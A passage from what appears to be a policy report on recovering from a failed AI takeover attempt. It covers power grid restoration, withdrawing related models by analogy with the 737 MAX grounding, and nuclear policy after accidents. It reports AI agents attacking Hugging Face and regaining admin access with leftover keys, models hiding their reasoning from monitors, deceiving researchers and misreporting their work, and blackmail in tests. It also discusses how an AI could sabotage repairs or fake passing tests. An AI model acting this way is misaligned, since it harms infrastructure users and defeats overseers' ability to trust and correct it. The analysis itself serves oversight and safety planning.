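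CIO Dive reports that Maersk's volume fell by only 20% in the meantime, even though the company was working essentially without computers. Staff communicated through WhatsApp groups and bought laptops from ordinary shops. The consulting firm Deloitte sent more than 130 people, some of whom studied the malware to stop it from infecting the new machines. Deloitte also describes security checks on more than 1,200 new servers.

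Maersk's annual report put its loss at $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. A White House assessment, which Xanni (2018) quotes from WIRED, put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. So Maersk, the best-known victim, bore at most about 3% of the total.

### Black start in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, though nobody had attacked them. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) quotes the official report, which calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that many problems combined to cause the collapse, including poor voltage control and generators disconnecting in Spain.

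Engineers call restarting a dead grid a black start. Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or diesel generators. They use the first station to power a line to a larger one nearby, which can then start.

Next, the operators connect customers in small groups. Supply has to match demand almost exactly, or the grid's frequency drifts from its normal 50 cycles per second and safety devices disconnect the generators. If a 100-megawatt station is supplying 50 megawatts, connecting a village that uses 5 megawatts is fairly safe, but connecting a town that uses 60 would black out the whole area again. Homes also draw more power than usual after a long outage, because all their refrigerators and heaters start at once.

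An "island" is a small working grid separate from the rest. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltage and frequency and align their cycles. The larger grid can then take on each new group of customers more easily.

Spain could restart its grid with help from France and Morocco, which still had power to send across the border. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain also had eight islands (sections of the grid operating separately) running, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's high-voltage network was fully back at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

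Some of the first black-start attempts failed and certain lines kept disconnecting, even though the equipment was intact and nobody was interfering. Digital Substation reports that the final investigation called for compulsory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to the equipment that controls voltage or protects the grid.

### When the equipment is destroyed

Crews in Ukraine, Spain and Portugal could restore power quickly because the heavy equipment still worked. If an attack had destroyed it, large transformers would have been the hardest items to replace. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then reach customers.

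Manufacturers build large transformers almost one at a time, averaging about 1.3 per design (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so a spare from one site often will not fit another. The largest weigh about 400 tons, and few American factories make them.

Buyers in most major markets already wait more than 24 months for a large transformer, up from a typical 7 to 14 months before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units in the United States.

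In an emergency, factories could move replacement transformers to the front of the queue, so the wait before the pandemic is probably a better guide than the current one to how long a few urgent orders would take. Governments might also take transformers meant for new data centres, though many would be the wrong design. ESS News lists data centres among the buyers competing for factory space.

Priority in factory orders helps much less if an attack destroys many transformers. Suppose it destroyed 200 and factories could replace ten a month by putting all other orders aside. The last area would wait 20 months for its transformer, plus the time needed to transport and install it. Engineers could reroute some power around the gaps, but a region that had lost most of its transformers might have to ration electricity for more than a year.

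### If an AI attacked many places at once

A widespread attack would not necessarily overwhelm the crews who restore power. Each Ukrainian company had its own engineers, so if 30 companies had been attacked instead of three, roughly ten times as many engineers would have been available to respond. If an AI only opened breakers, local crews might restore much of a continent's power within a day or two, provided they still knew how to operate the grid by hand and could talk to each other.

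Staffing substations this way for months would be harder. Keeping two people on duty around the clock at one substation takes about ten employees, so 50 substations need 500 people and 5,000 need 50,000. Few power companies keep that many trained workers in reserve, since automation was meant to make them unnecessary.

Outside help would also run short. If 1,000 companies each needed as many consultants as Maersk did, they would need 130,000 in total. E-ISAC and SANS recommend that power companies lend each other staff and equipment after a cyberattack, but this works only if some of them are unharmed. Spain could probably have restarted without France and Morocco, though more slowly. Maersk would have had much more trouble recovering without WhatsApp, shops or flights from Africa. A government that disconnected its country's networks to stop an AI could make all three unavailable.

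Lee and Conway think large attacks have become easier because more sites use the same equipment. They say the software used in the 2016 attack could have worked at every transmission substation in the world that had the equipment it was written for. In the past, sites differed enough that hackers had to adapt their attack to each one. An AI that could adapt the attack itself might be able to disable many sites even if they were different.

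However, hackers can get into a site without managing to shut it down. On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 people. They disrupted communications, but electricity and heat kept flowing (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). The hackers' aim was sabotage, so they probably failed to stop the supply rather than chose not to.

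The Polish case is less encouraging, because it suggests that finding all the damage can take months. In August, CERT Polska (2026), the country's cybersecurity response team, revealed that the same campaign had hit a second heat plant. The investigation took more than three months and found that the hackers had got in through a private mobile-data connection, which investigators had not seen before. After an attack on thousands of sites, engineers might spend months working on equipment without knowing whether an AI had tampered with it.

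### If the AI were still there

Nobody was undoing the repairs at Maersk or in Spain. NotPetya spread automatically after its release, and the Iberian blackout was not caused by an attack. An AI still inside a power company's network, however, could open the breakers again as soon as operators reconnected their controls. It could also wipe newly rebuilt servers or show operators false readings.

Manual control is the best protection, because an AI on the network cannot operate a breaker that engineers have disconnected. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. But crews would have to stay in manual mode until they were confident that the network was clean, and searching for surviving copies of the AI could take a long time. The Ukrainian companies went without automation for almost a year, even though their attackers were no longer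 disrupting operations.

A black start would also be much harder without trustworthy computers. Operators have to compare voltage and frequency at places hundreds of kilometres apart, and they need phones or radios that work during a blackout. E-ISAC and SANS suggest preparing to run the grid as separate islands if some equipment takes a long time to recover. Islands waste some generating capacity and are more likely to run short of power, but crews can manage them with less information from elsewhere, and a failure in one does not necessarily spread to the others.

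Offline copies are a weaker defence against an AI that has been present for months. Maersk's copy of its directory from just before the attack was clean because NotPetya did its damage in minutes. If an AI had been changing files for six months, a backup from last week would contain its changes. Engineers could go back to a copy from before the intrusion, but they would lose six months of records, and they might not know when the intrusion began.

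A company can get around this by storing programs separately from records. It can then reinstall its software from old, trusted copies and add recent records after checking them. E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping copies of essential installation files with digital fingerprints that reveal any later change. They also advise power companies to prepare for a "cyber blackstart", in which they rebuild their computers from nothing. The fingerprints would not help if the software was already compromised when the company stored it. NotPetya, for example, reached its first victims through the genuine update system of a Ukrainian accounting program.

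### If the repairs were part of the attack

The apparent trap at the Kyiv substation may be the most useful precedent for an AI attack, because it would have made a fast repair cause the damage. Engineers might have done better to leave the power off until they had tested the relays. But if testing took four hours per substation, a crew working a 12-hour shift could reconnect only three, and families would go longer without heat because of a trap that might not exist.

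An AI could also sabotage the few "black-start" power stations, which can start without power from the grid. A power company's restart plan lists them, so an AI that had read the company's files would know which to attack first. Regular black-start tests would help, though an AI could leave a station working normally during the tests and disable it later. Paper copies of the plan and a few stations with purely manual controls would be more reliable.

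Traps are hard to set, however. The hackers in 2016 had already attacked Ukraine's grid once, and they still seem to have made a simple addressing mistake. E-ISAC and SANS think the 2015 hackers tested their methods on their own equipment. An AI making a premature attempt might not have the equipment or the time to do the same.

Engineers now use AI to study malware, write code and search records. After a failed takeover attempt, the model they relied on might be related to the attacker, as in the Hugging Face investigation. Maersk did not have this problem in 2017, when its engineers worked without AI. Repair crews could do the same, but only if enough of them still had the skills.

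## Withdrawing related models, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Like repair crews, hospitals, companies and armies would have to check whether the AI they use is related to the attacker. A sibling model is one that shares weights, training data or training methods with the AI that misbehaved. Even a sibling that has done nothing wrong may have the same goals and be waiting for a better chance.

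Aviation regulators faced a simpler version of this problem in 2019. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed less than five months apart, and regulators had to decide whether to ground hundreds of others that were flying normally.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after take-off. The model had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, and the pilots could not overcome the software's repeated commands.

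The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had approved the design, issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China and Indonesia grounded the plane the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA did the same a few hours later.

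New evidence had changed the FAA's mind. Refined satellite data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dipped much as the Lion Air one had. Investigators had also found wreckage suggesting that the tail was set to push the nose down. This did not prove that the crashes had the same cause, and in its order the FAA claimed only that they might.

The other regulators grounded the plane without waiting for evidence that the two crashes were linked. Two crashes of a new type so close together were reason enough, since they could lift the grounding later if the causes turned out to be unrelated. The FAA wanted evidence first and was lucky to get it within three days. After a takeover attempt, finding evidence about a shared cause could take weeks or months, which is how long METR expects a thorough investigation of an AI's training to last.

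The FAA grounded both versions of the MAX then in service, but older 737s kept flying because they did not have MCAS. Regulators could decide which planes to ground by checking for a known component. Researchers cannot yet reliably find the part of an AI model that makes it seek control, so they would have to guess which other models have it.

### The conditions for return

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) describes the grounding as the longest of a jetliner in US history. A directive that the FAA (2020) issued the same day required operators to install new flight-control and display software, reroute some wiring, test the type of sensor that had given MCAS false readings and make a check flight before each aircraft could carry passengers again. Pilots also had to complete new training.

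Other countries made their own decisions about the aircraft instead of relying on the American one. FlightGlobal (2020) quotes the FAA as describing an "unprecedented level of collaborative and independent reviews" by aviation authorities. The EU cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

Boeing could identify a cause, fix it and show that the fix worked. An AI developer would find the last step hardest because a misaligned model, unlike the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software, might recognise that it was being tested and behave well in order to get back into service.

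Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a sibling model shares the attacker's goals. If a model with those goals would fail their tests 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would recognise the tests and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, so investigators could run such tests for 20 months and learn very little.

### The models behind the Hugging Face attack

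OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face and cut off researchers' access. By 23 July 2026, three days after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI had locked down the weights of every version in the model family except one, which it missed. On 25 July it also stopped training and running models derived from the prototype. Withdrawing these models was easy because only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype and no customer depended on it.

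GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, stayed on sale. OpenAI updated it in August, and Seetharaman reported that on 1 September it was still the most advanced OpenAI model available to the public. It played a smaller part in the attack, but one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials before failing to get further. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

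The best argument for leaving the model in service is that customers were using it with safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test. OpenAI later measured how readily a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of task, and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

That is a good reason to restrict a model that cheats to finish a task, rather than withdraw it. It is a much weaker reason to trust a model that seeks control, which could behave well wherever the safeguards were on and wait for a setting where they were off.

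The agents that used leftover keys to regain administrator access on 19 July ran on a third model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI says the two models are distinct and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company also told Fortune (2026) that Astra was not part of the Hugging Face incident.

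OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. It released Astra in September. According to Transformer, the model's safety documents showed that it was much harder to monitor than its predecessors, could change its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was remarkably aware of being tested.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

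On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

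OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the document, that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means developers are losing ground.

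OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model it distrusts. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would ground a model already in use, because nobody outside OpenAI relied on Astra yet.

The case also shows how little outsiders know about which models are related. In October, OpenAI published safety test results for GPT-6.1 Terra, which shares a version number with the shelved model. Outsiders cannot tell from version numbers alone whether those two models share weights or training data, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separately trained model. A regulator can answer the equivalent question about an aircraft in minutes by checking its type certificate. Developers could keep a similar record of each model's ancestry and give it to governments before an emergency.

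### How widely a flaw might be shared

A model's closest relatives are copies of the same weights, which have the same dispositions but can act differently when given different instructions, tools or memories. In July, some of the agents that found the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face and others refused, even though OpenAI was running the test mainly on one model. One copy's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

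Later versions may inherit a flaw or lose it, depending on when the model acquired it. The prototype learned to misuse OpenAI's package service during training, so a version saved before it learned this might not do it. Developers could look for when the behaviour appeared and go back to an earlier version. This would work less well if the model had learned to hide its goals long before it acted on them.

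Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model was misaligned, a model trained on its numbers picked up some of the misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

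The hidden transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models. A company that distils a rival's model into its own is therefore less exposed to it, though the company's model could still copy bad behaviour visible in the rival's outputs. The company might also conceal the relationship, and a developer that cannot prevent unauthorised distillation will not know all the models related to its own. OpenAI strengthened its protections against such distillation for GPT-6.2.

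Models with no common ancestor can also share a flaw if their developers use similar methods. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), from Anthropic, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80%. Some other models rarely did.

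The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and blackmail is much less serious than a takeover. But the result is a reason to doubt that a flaw found in one company's models is confined to them. If the attacker's goals came from training similar to that used at other companies, withdrawing only one company's models would leave much of the danger in place.

### When withdrawal is worth its cost

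A regulator can compare the expected loss from leaving a model in service with the cost of taking it out. Let q be the chance that the model makes a damaging attempt during the review, H the loss if it does, and C the cost of withdrawing it. The regulator should ground the model while

q × H > C

Suppose H is $10 trillion, which is within the range of Lloyd's scenarios for an attack on a payments system, and C is $5 billion. The model should then be grounded if q is above 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. If q is 0.1%, for example, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model should be grounded. If q is 0.01%, it is $1 billion and the model should stay in service.

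Nobody could measure such a small chance precisely, but the rule is still useful because it shows how little suspicion is needed to justify withdrawing a model when the possible loss is enormous. A regulator who waited for proof that a related model was dangerous would demand hundreds of times more certainty than these figures justify.

The next table applies the rule to different models related to an AI that has attempted a takeover. All the probabilities are invented, including the assumed 1% chance that a model with the attacker's goals makes a damaging attempt during a three-month review.

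| Relation to the attacker | Chance of sharing its goals | q | Expected loss | Ground at a cost of $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 90% | 0.9% | $90 billion | Yes |
| Later version | 40% | 0.4% | $40 billion | Yes |
| Distilled from it | 20% | 0.2% | $20 billion | Yes |
| Rival's model, similar methods | 3% | 0.03% | $3 billion | No |

If the 1% were 0.1%, only the models with the same weights would be worth grounding. The result for rivals also depends on treating each model separately. Grounding every company's models at once would remove more risk but cost far more than $5 billion, because customers would have nothing to switch to.

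At $5 billion every three months, a grounding as long as the 737 MAX's would cost about $33 billion. The regulator would have to keep revising q as evidence came in, and might have to return a model to service while still fairly unsure about it.

Unlike an aircraft, a misaligned AI might react to the news that it is about to be withdrawn. In the timing model of premature attempts, an AI has more reason to act at once when it is less likely to survive unchanged. If a government announced that a review of sibling models would start next month, it would give them a reason to attack before then. It would do better to cut off their access first and explain afterwards. Storing the weights rather than deleting them might also help, since a model that could one day return to service has a little more to lose by attacking.

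### Hospitals, armies and repair crews

Withdrawing a model does more harm when the model is hard to replace. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, the 387 aircraft in service were a small part of the world's airline fleet, and airlines could fly other types. A hospital that used a suspect model to read scans could go back to human readers only if it still employed enough of them. Some patients would be harmed while they waited, so C should include deaths as well as lost revenue.

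Exempting essential services could make a withdrawal worthwhile when a full one would not be. Suppose hospitals and power companies account for 80% of the cost of withdrawal but only 10% of the risk, because they run the model on isolated computers. With q at 0.02%, a full withdrawal would cost $5 billion and prevent $2 billion of expected losses. Exempting hospitals and power companies would reduce the cost to $1 billion and still prevent $1.8 billion of those losses.

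Armed forces would probably ask for an exemption too, but they have a weaker case. A commander may fear that a rival state whose models are still running will exploit the gap. But a model connected to weapons or intelligence systems could do exceptional damage, so H is higher for it than for a model that summarises medical notes.

The repair effort would need AI that people could trust. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff were already containing the attack and reconstructing it with their own open-source models. The closest equivalent to switching to another type of aircraft is switching to an unrelated model. Hospitals and power companies could keep an unrelated model available and practise switching to it, although the blackmail experiment suggests that models from different companies may not be fully independent.

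### Open weights

Nobody can fully withdraw a model once its weights are public. In 2025, while delaying an OpenAI model that people could download and run themselves, Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", AiNews reported. A government could order websites to stop distributing such a model and cloud companies to stop running it, but copies on private computers would remain.

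Withdrawal would then remove only part of the risk. If q is 0.1% and an order reaches copies that account for 40% of the danger, it prevents $4 billion of expected losses rather than $10 billion, which no longer justifies a cost of $5 billion. The order would also mainly affect people who obey the law. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of those in the Hugging Face attack soon, so some of the most worrying related models may be impossible to withdraw by the time anyone wants to. For open models, the useful time to apply the decision rule is before release.

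### Who could order a withdrawal

The US government has already caused a company to withdraw leading models. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export control order on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic introduced safeguards. It also delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6, which the Commerce Department approved after further tests. The Decoder points out that there were no binding standards for releasing such models.

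So the government can act fast without an AI law. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a company might challenge their use against a model that was dangerous inside the country. The FAA has a much better tool, because it can order action on a whole aircraft type if an unsafe condition exists in one aircraft and is likely to exist in others of the same design. AI law has no established equivalent of "the same design" for models.

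The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting a general power to withdraw models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not cover military uses, and it largely exempts research before a model goes on the market, so it might not have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

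Withdrawing an AI model in one region would also protect people there less than grounding a plane does. China could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace whatever the FAA decided, but a European order would not stop an AI on American servers from attacking European banks over the internet.

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act's triggers for a shutdown order, such as serious harm or resistance to control, fit the attacking model better than a related model that has so far behaved well. The bill also exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its reporting duty, and a developer might try to apply that exemption to an attack that began inside a test, as the one on Hugging Face did.

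Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator might have to argue during an emergency about what counts as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Officials could use that review to ask which earlier models it was derived from, but the review would not catch a related model that comes under suspicion only after release.

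The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would be in the best position to know which models were related and which customers depended on them. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, nearly as long as the 737 MAX was grounded.

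## Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Some countries have kept nuclear power out for decades, while others went on building reactors with little change. The industry's three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, left a long record of how governments treat a technology after it fails.

### Three accidents

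At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of a reactor while the control panel did not show the fault. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that about half the core melted but the steel vessel around it held. Researchers have traced no deaths to the accident.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators broke several safety rules while testing a reactor with serious design flaws. The reactor exploded, burned for ten days and spread fallout over much of Europe. About 30 people died within months. Estimates of the eventual toll vary widely, mainly because they include different numbers of people and assume different amounts of harm from very small doses. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. A 2006 study led by the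 UN's cancer research agency estimated about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace estimated 93,000. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because they would be hidden among many millions of ordinary cancers.

At Fukushima, a 14-metre tsunami flooded the backup generators and three reactors melted down. They released 8% to 31% as much radioactivity as Chernobyl, by Csereklyei's figures. About 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*). Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation, but more than 2,000 to the hardships of evacuation and displacement in Fukushima prefecture. The evacuation was meant to protect people but did much of the harm, as a network shutdown could during an AI attack.

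Reactors of the same design as the one that failed often returned to service. The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl restarted, and the last ran until 2000. Engineers added safeguards to eleven others of that type and made their emergency shutdown faster, and all eleven were still operating when Csereklyei wrote. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985. Engineers knew what to fix, and the Soviet Union in particular needed the electricity.

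### How countries reacted

| Country | Restraint | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980 referendum, followed by a plan to close all reactors by 2010 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 |
| Italy | 1987 referendum; last reactors closed in 1990 | Voters rejected a return in 2011; government approved a bill to allow one in 2025 |
| Germany | Phase-out agreed in 2000, relaxed in 2010, restored in 2011 | Last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
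| Belgium | 2003 law to close all reactors by 2025 | Parliament repealed it in 2025 |
| Japan | All reactors offline after Fukushima | 15 restarted by 2026 |
| France | No general phase-out | Planning new reactors |
| China | Paused approvals in 2011–2012 | Resumed large-scale construction |

Germany shows how much the response to an accident can depend on politics. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. A few months later, with state elections approaching, it responded to Fukushima by taking the oldest ones offline, and parliament then voted to close the rest by 2022. The accident had mainly changed what voters and ministers thought could happen in a rich country with good engineers, since the German reactors were the same as before.

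Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, but its government was planning new ones when the Fukushima accident happened. In a referendum three months later, about 94% of voters opposed the plan. A second accident can therefore renew restraint that has started to weaken.

According to NucNet, a nuclear news service, an official review found that Fukushima led to clear policy changes in Western Europe but had little effect on long-term plans in China and South Korea.

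### How much the accidents changed

Construction starts are a better measure of restraint than speeches or even laws. Csereklyei modeled them using data from 31 countries for 1965 to 2009. Based on a country's energy use and its construction starts the year before, the model predicts how much reactor capacity the country would begin building, then estimates what difference each accident made.

Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on reactor construction starts worldwide, though it had a large one in the United States. For Chernobyl, the estimates imply that construction starts fell by about 56%, or by 42% if the model also includes a steady downward trend. The Chernobyl effect ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005. In Germany, Belgium and Canada, it lasted at least until the data ended.

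These percentages are less reliable than they look. In at least half of the observations, the country didn't start building any reactors. Csereklyei also tried more than 30,000 combinations of dates for each country, kept the one that fitted best and tested the accidents' effects on the same data, which makes an effect easier to find. The model attributes a slowdown in France to Chernobyl, but Csereklyei thinks it may have happened because the country already had nearly all the reactors it needed.

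Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied 34 countries in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They found that after Chernobyl, the yearly growth in operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per democracy, but by no more than about 0.3 per country elsewhere. Part of the drop must have had earlier causes, because reactors usually take at least five years to build and utilities had ordered the ones that opened in the late 1980s long before the accident.

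The American case supports this. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, calculate that about 40% of the country's reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, so utilities had far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates also reached about 20% just as they were trying to finance expensive plants.

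Koomey and Hultman accept that stricter rules after the accident delayed some reactors and raised their cost, but they think the other causes together did more to reduce new orders. Their case is convincing because orders had almost stopped before the accident. If AI investment fell after a failed takeover attempt, high costs or disappointing profits might likewise explain more of the fall than caution would, and the fall could end when business improved.

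### What happened to public opinion

Fear of nuclear power rose quickly after Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues cite Finnish surveys in which positive views fell from 35% to 22% and negative views rose from 32% to 44%. In Sweden, wind and rain spread the fallout unevenly, so Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, could compare towns that received different amounts. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that people in more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The rise in opposition to nuclear power came from people who followed local media closely.

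The American response to Fukushima was weaker. The polling company Gallup found 57% support for nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later. Makarin and colleagues point to a fall in Gallup's figure from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but most of that decline came more than a year after the accident, when oil and gas were cheap, so Fukushima is a poor explanation for it. By 2025, support was back to 61%.

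### Why governments changed course

Energy shortages have done more than new safety evidence to bring nuclear power back. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Europe lost much of its Russian gas, Belgium decided to keep two reactors running until 2035, and three years later it repealed its nuclear phase-out. But Germany kept its last three reactors running for only a few extra months. Climate policy also helped in Finland, which approved a new reactor in the early 2000s partly to reduce emissions.

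Japan has been slow to return to nuclear power. The government had restarted 14 reactors before 2026. In January, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima, restarted its first reactor since the disaster, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Yamaguchi connects the restart to a global oil crisis. The American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026) quotes an opposition leader who called for full use of nuclear power as the conflict with Iran pushed up energy bills.

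Expected demand from AI data centres is another reason. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview from Nippon.com, reports that the government announced a policy in July of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s. But fifteen years after the accident, fewer than half of Japan's operable reactors have restarted. Eighteen still need permission to do so, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026), and storage pools for spent fuel are nearly 80% full.

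Data centres have also revived American plants that closed for commercial reasons. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut down in 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap gas and weak growth in electricity demand among the reasons for such closures. In 2024, the plant's owner agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. That year, regulators also cleared Michigan's Palisades plant, which closed in 2022, to operate again.

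### Safety reforms that lasted

Bans on nuclear power have fared very differently from safety reforms. A ban becomes more expensive with each year that electricity is scarce, and a new government can win votes by lifting it. Safety reforms let the industry continue, so the industry has less reason to fight them. Operators may want them, because an accident at one company's plant can turn the public against other companies' plants too.

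That shared interest led Soviet and Western operators to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, before the Cold War ended. Its members inspect each other's plants and exchange reports of accidents and near misses.

Governments also took on new duties to each other after Chernobyl. In 1986, the Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell people living near the plant about the accident, and air monitors in Sweden detected the radiation before Moscow acknowledged it. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to report immediately any accident that could spread radiation across a border. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. By comparison, no treaty required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and it took 83 days to do so.

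The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It requires countries to report regularly on their safety measures and answer questions from other members, but it has no penalties. After Fukushima, the European Union put its reactors through "stress tests", which examined whether they could survive extreme earthquakes and floods and a complete loss of power or cooling. Experts from other countries checked the results. The EU later required regular reviews of particular safety topics.

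Even lasting rules need inspectors who can catch people breaking them. In January 2026, it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. Japan's nuclear regulator, created after Fukushima, halted its safety review of the plant. In September, the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned. The regulator did its job, but only after the company had spent years using false data to prepare for a restart.

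### The cost of restraint

Countries that gave up reactors often burned more coal and gas, and the pollution killed people. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They used satellite measurements to estimate how nuclear plants affect local air pollution, then applied that estimate to the reactors countries did not build.

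The researchers warn against taking the global figure literally. The American figure is probably much too high, because utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before Chernobyl. The researchers also could not calculate how many lives the slowdown saved by preventing meltdowns. It may have saved fewer than expected, because countries kept older reactors running past their planned retirement, and older reactors had more accidents.

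Germany gives a better estimate because its decision had a clear date. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which put the cost of closing half the country's reactors at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. An earlier version of that study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. At that rate, the replacement power would kill more people within four years than the Chernobyl Forum expected the accident to kill in total. Closing coal plants first and reactors later would have avoided many of those deaths.

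### When restraint held

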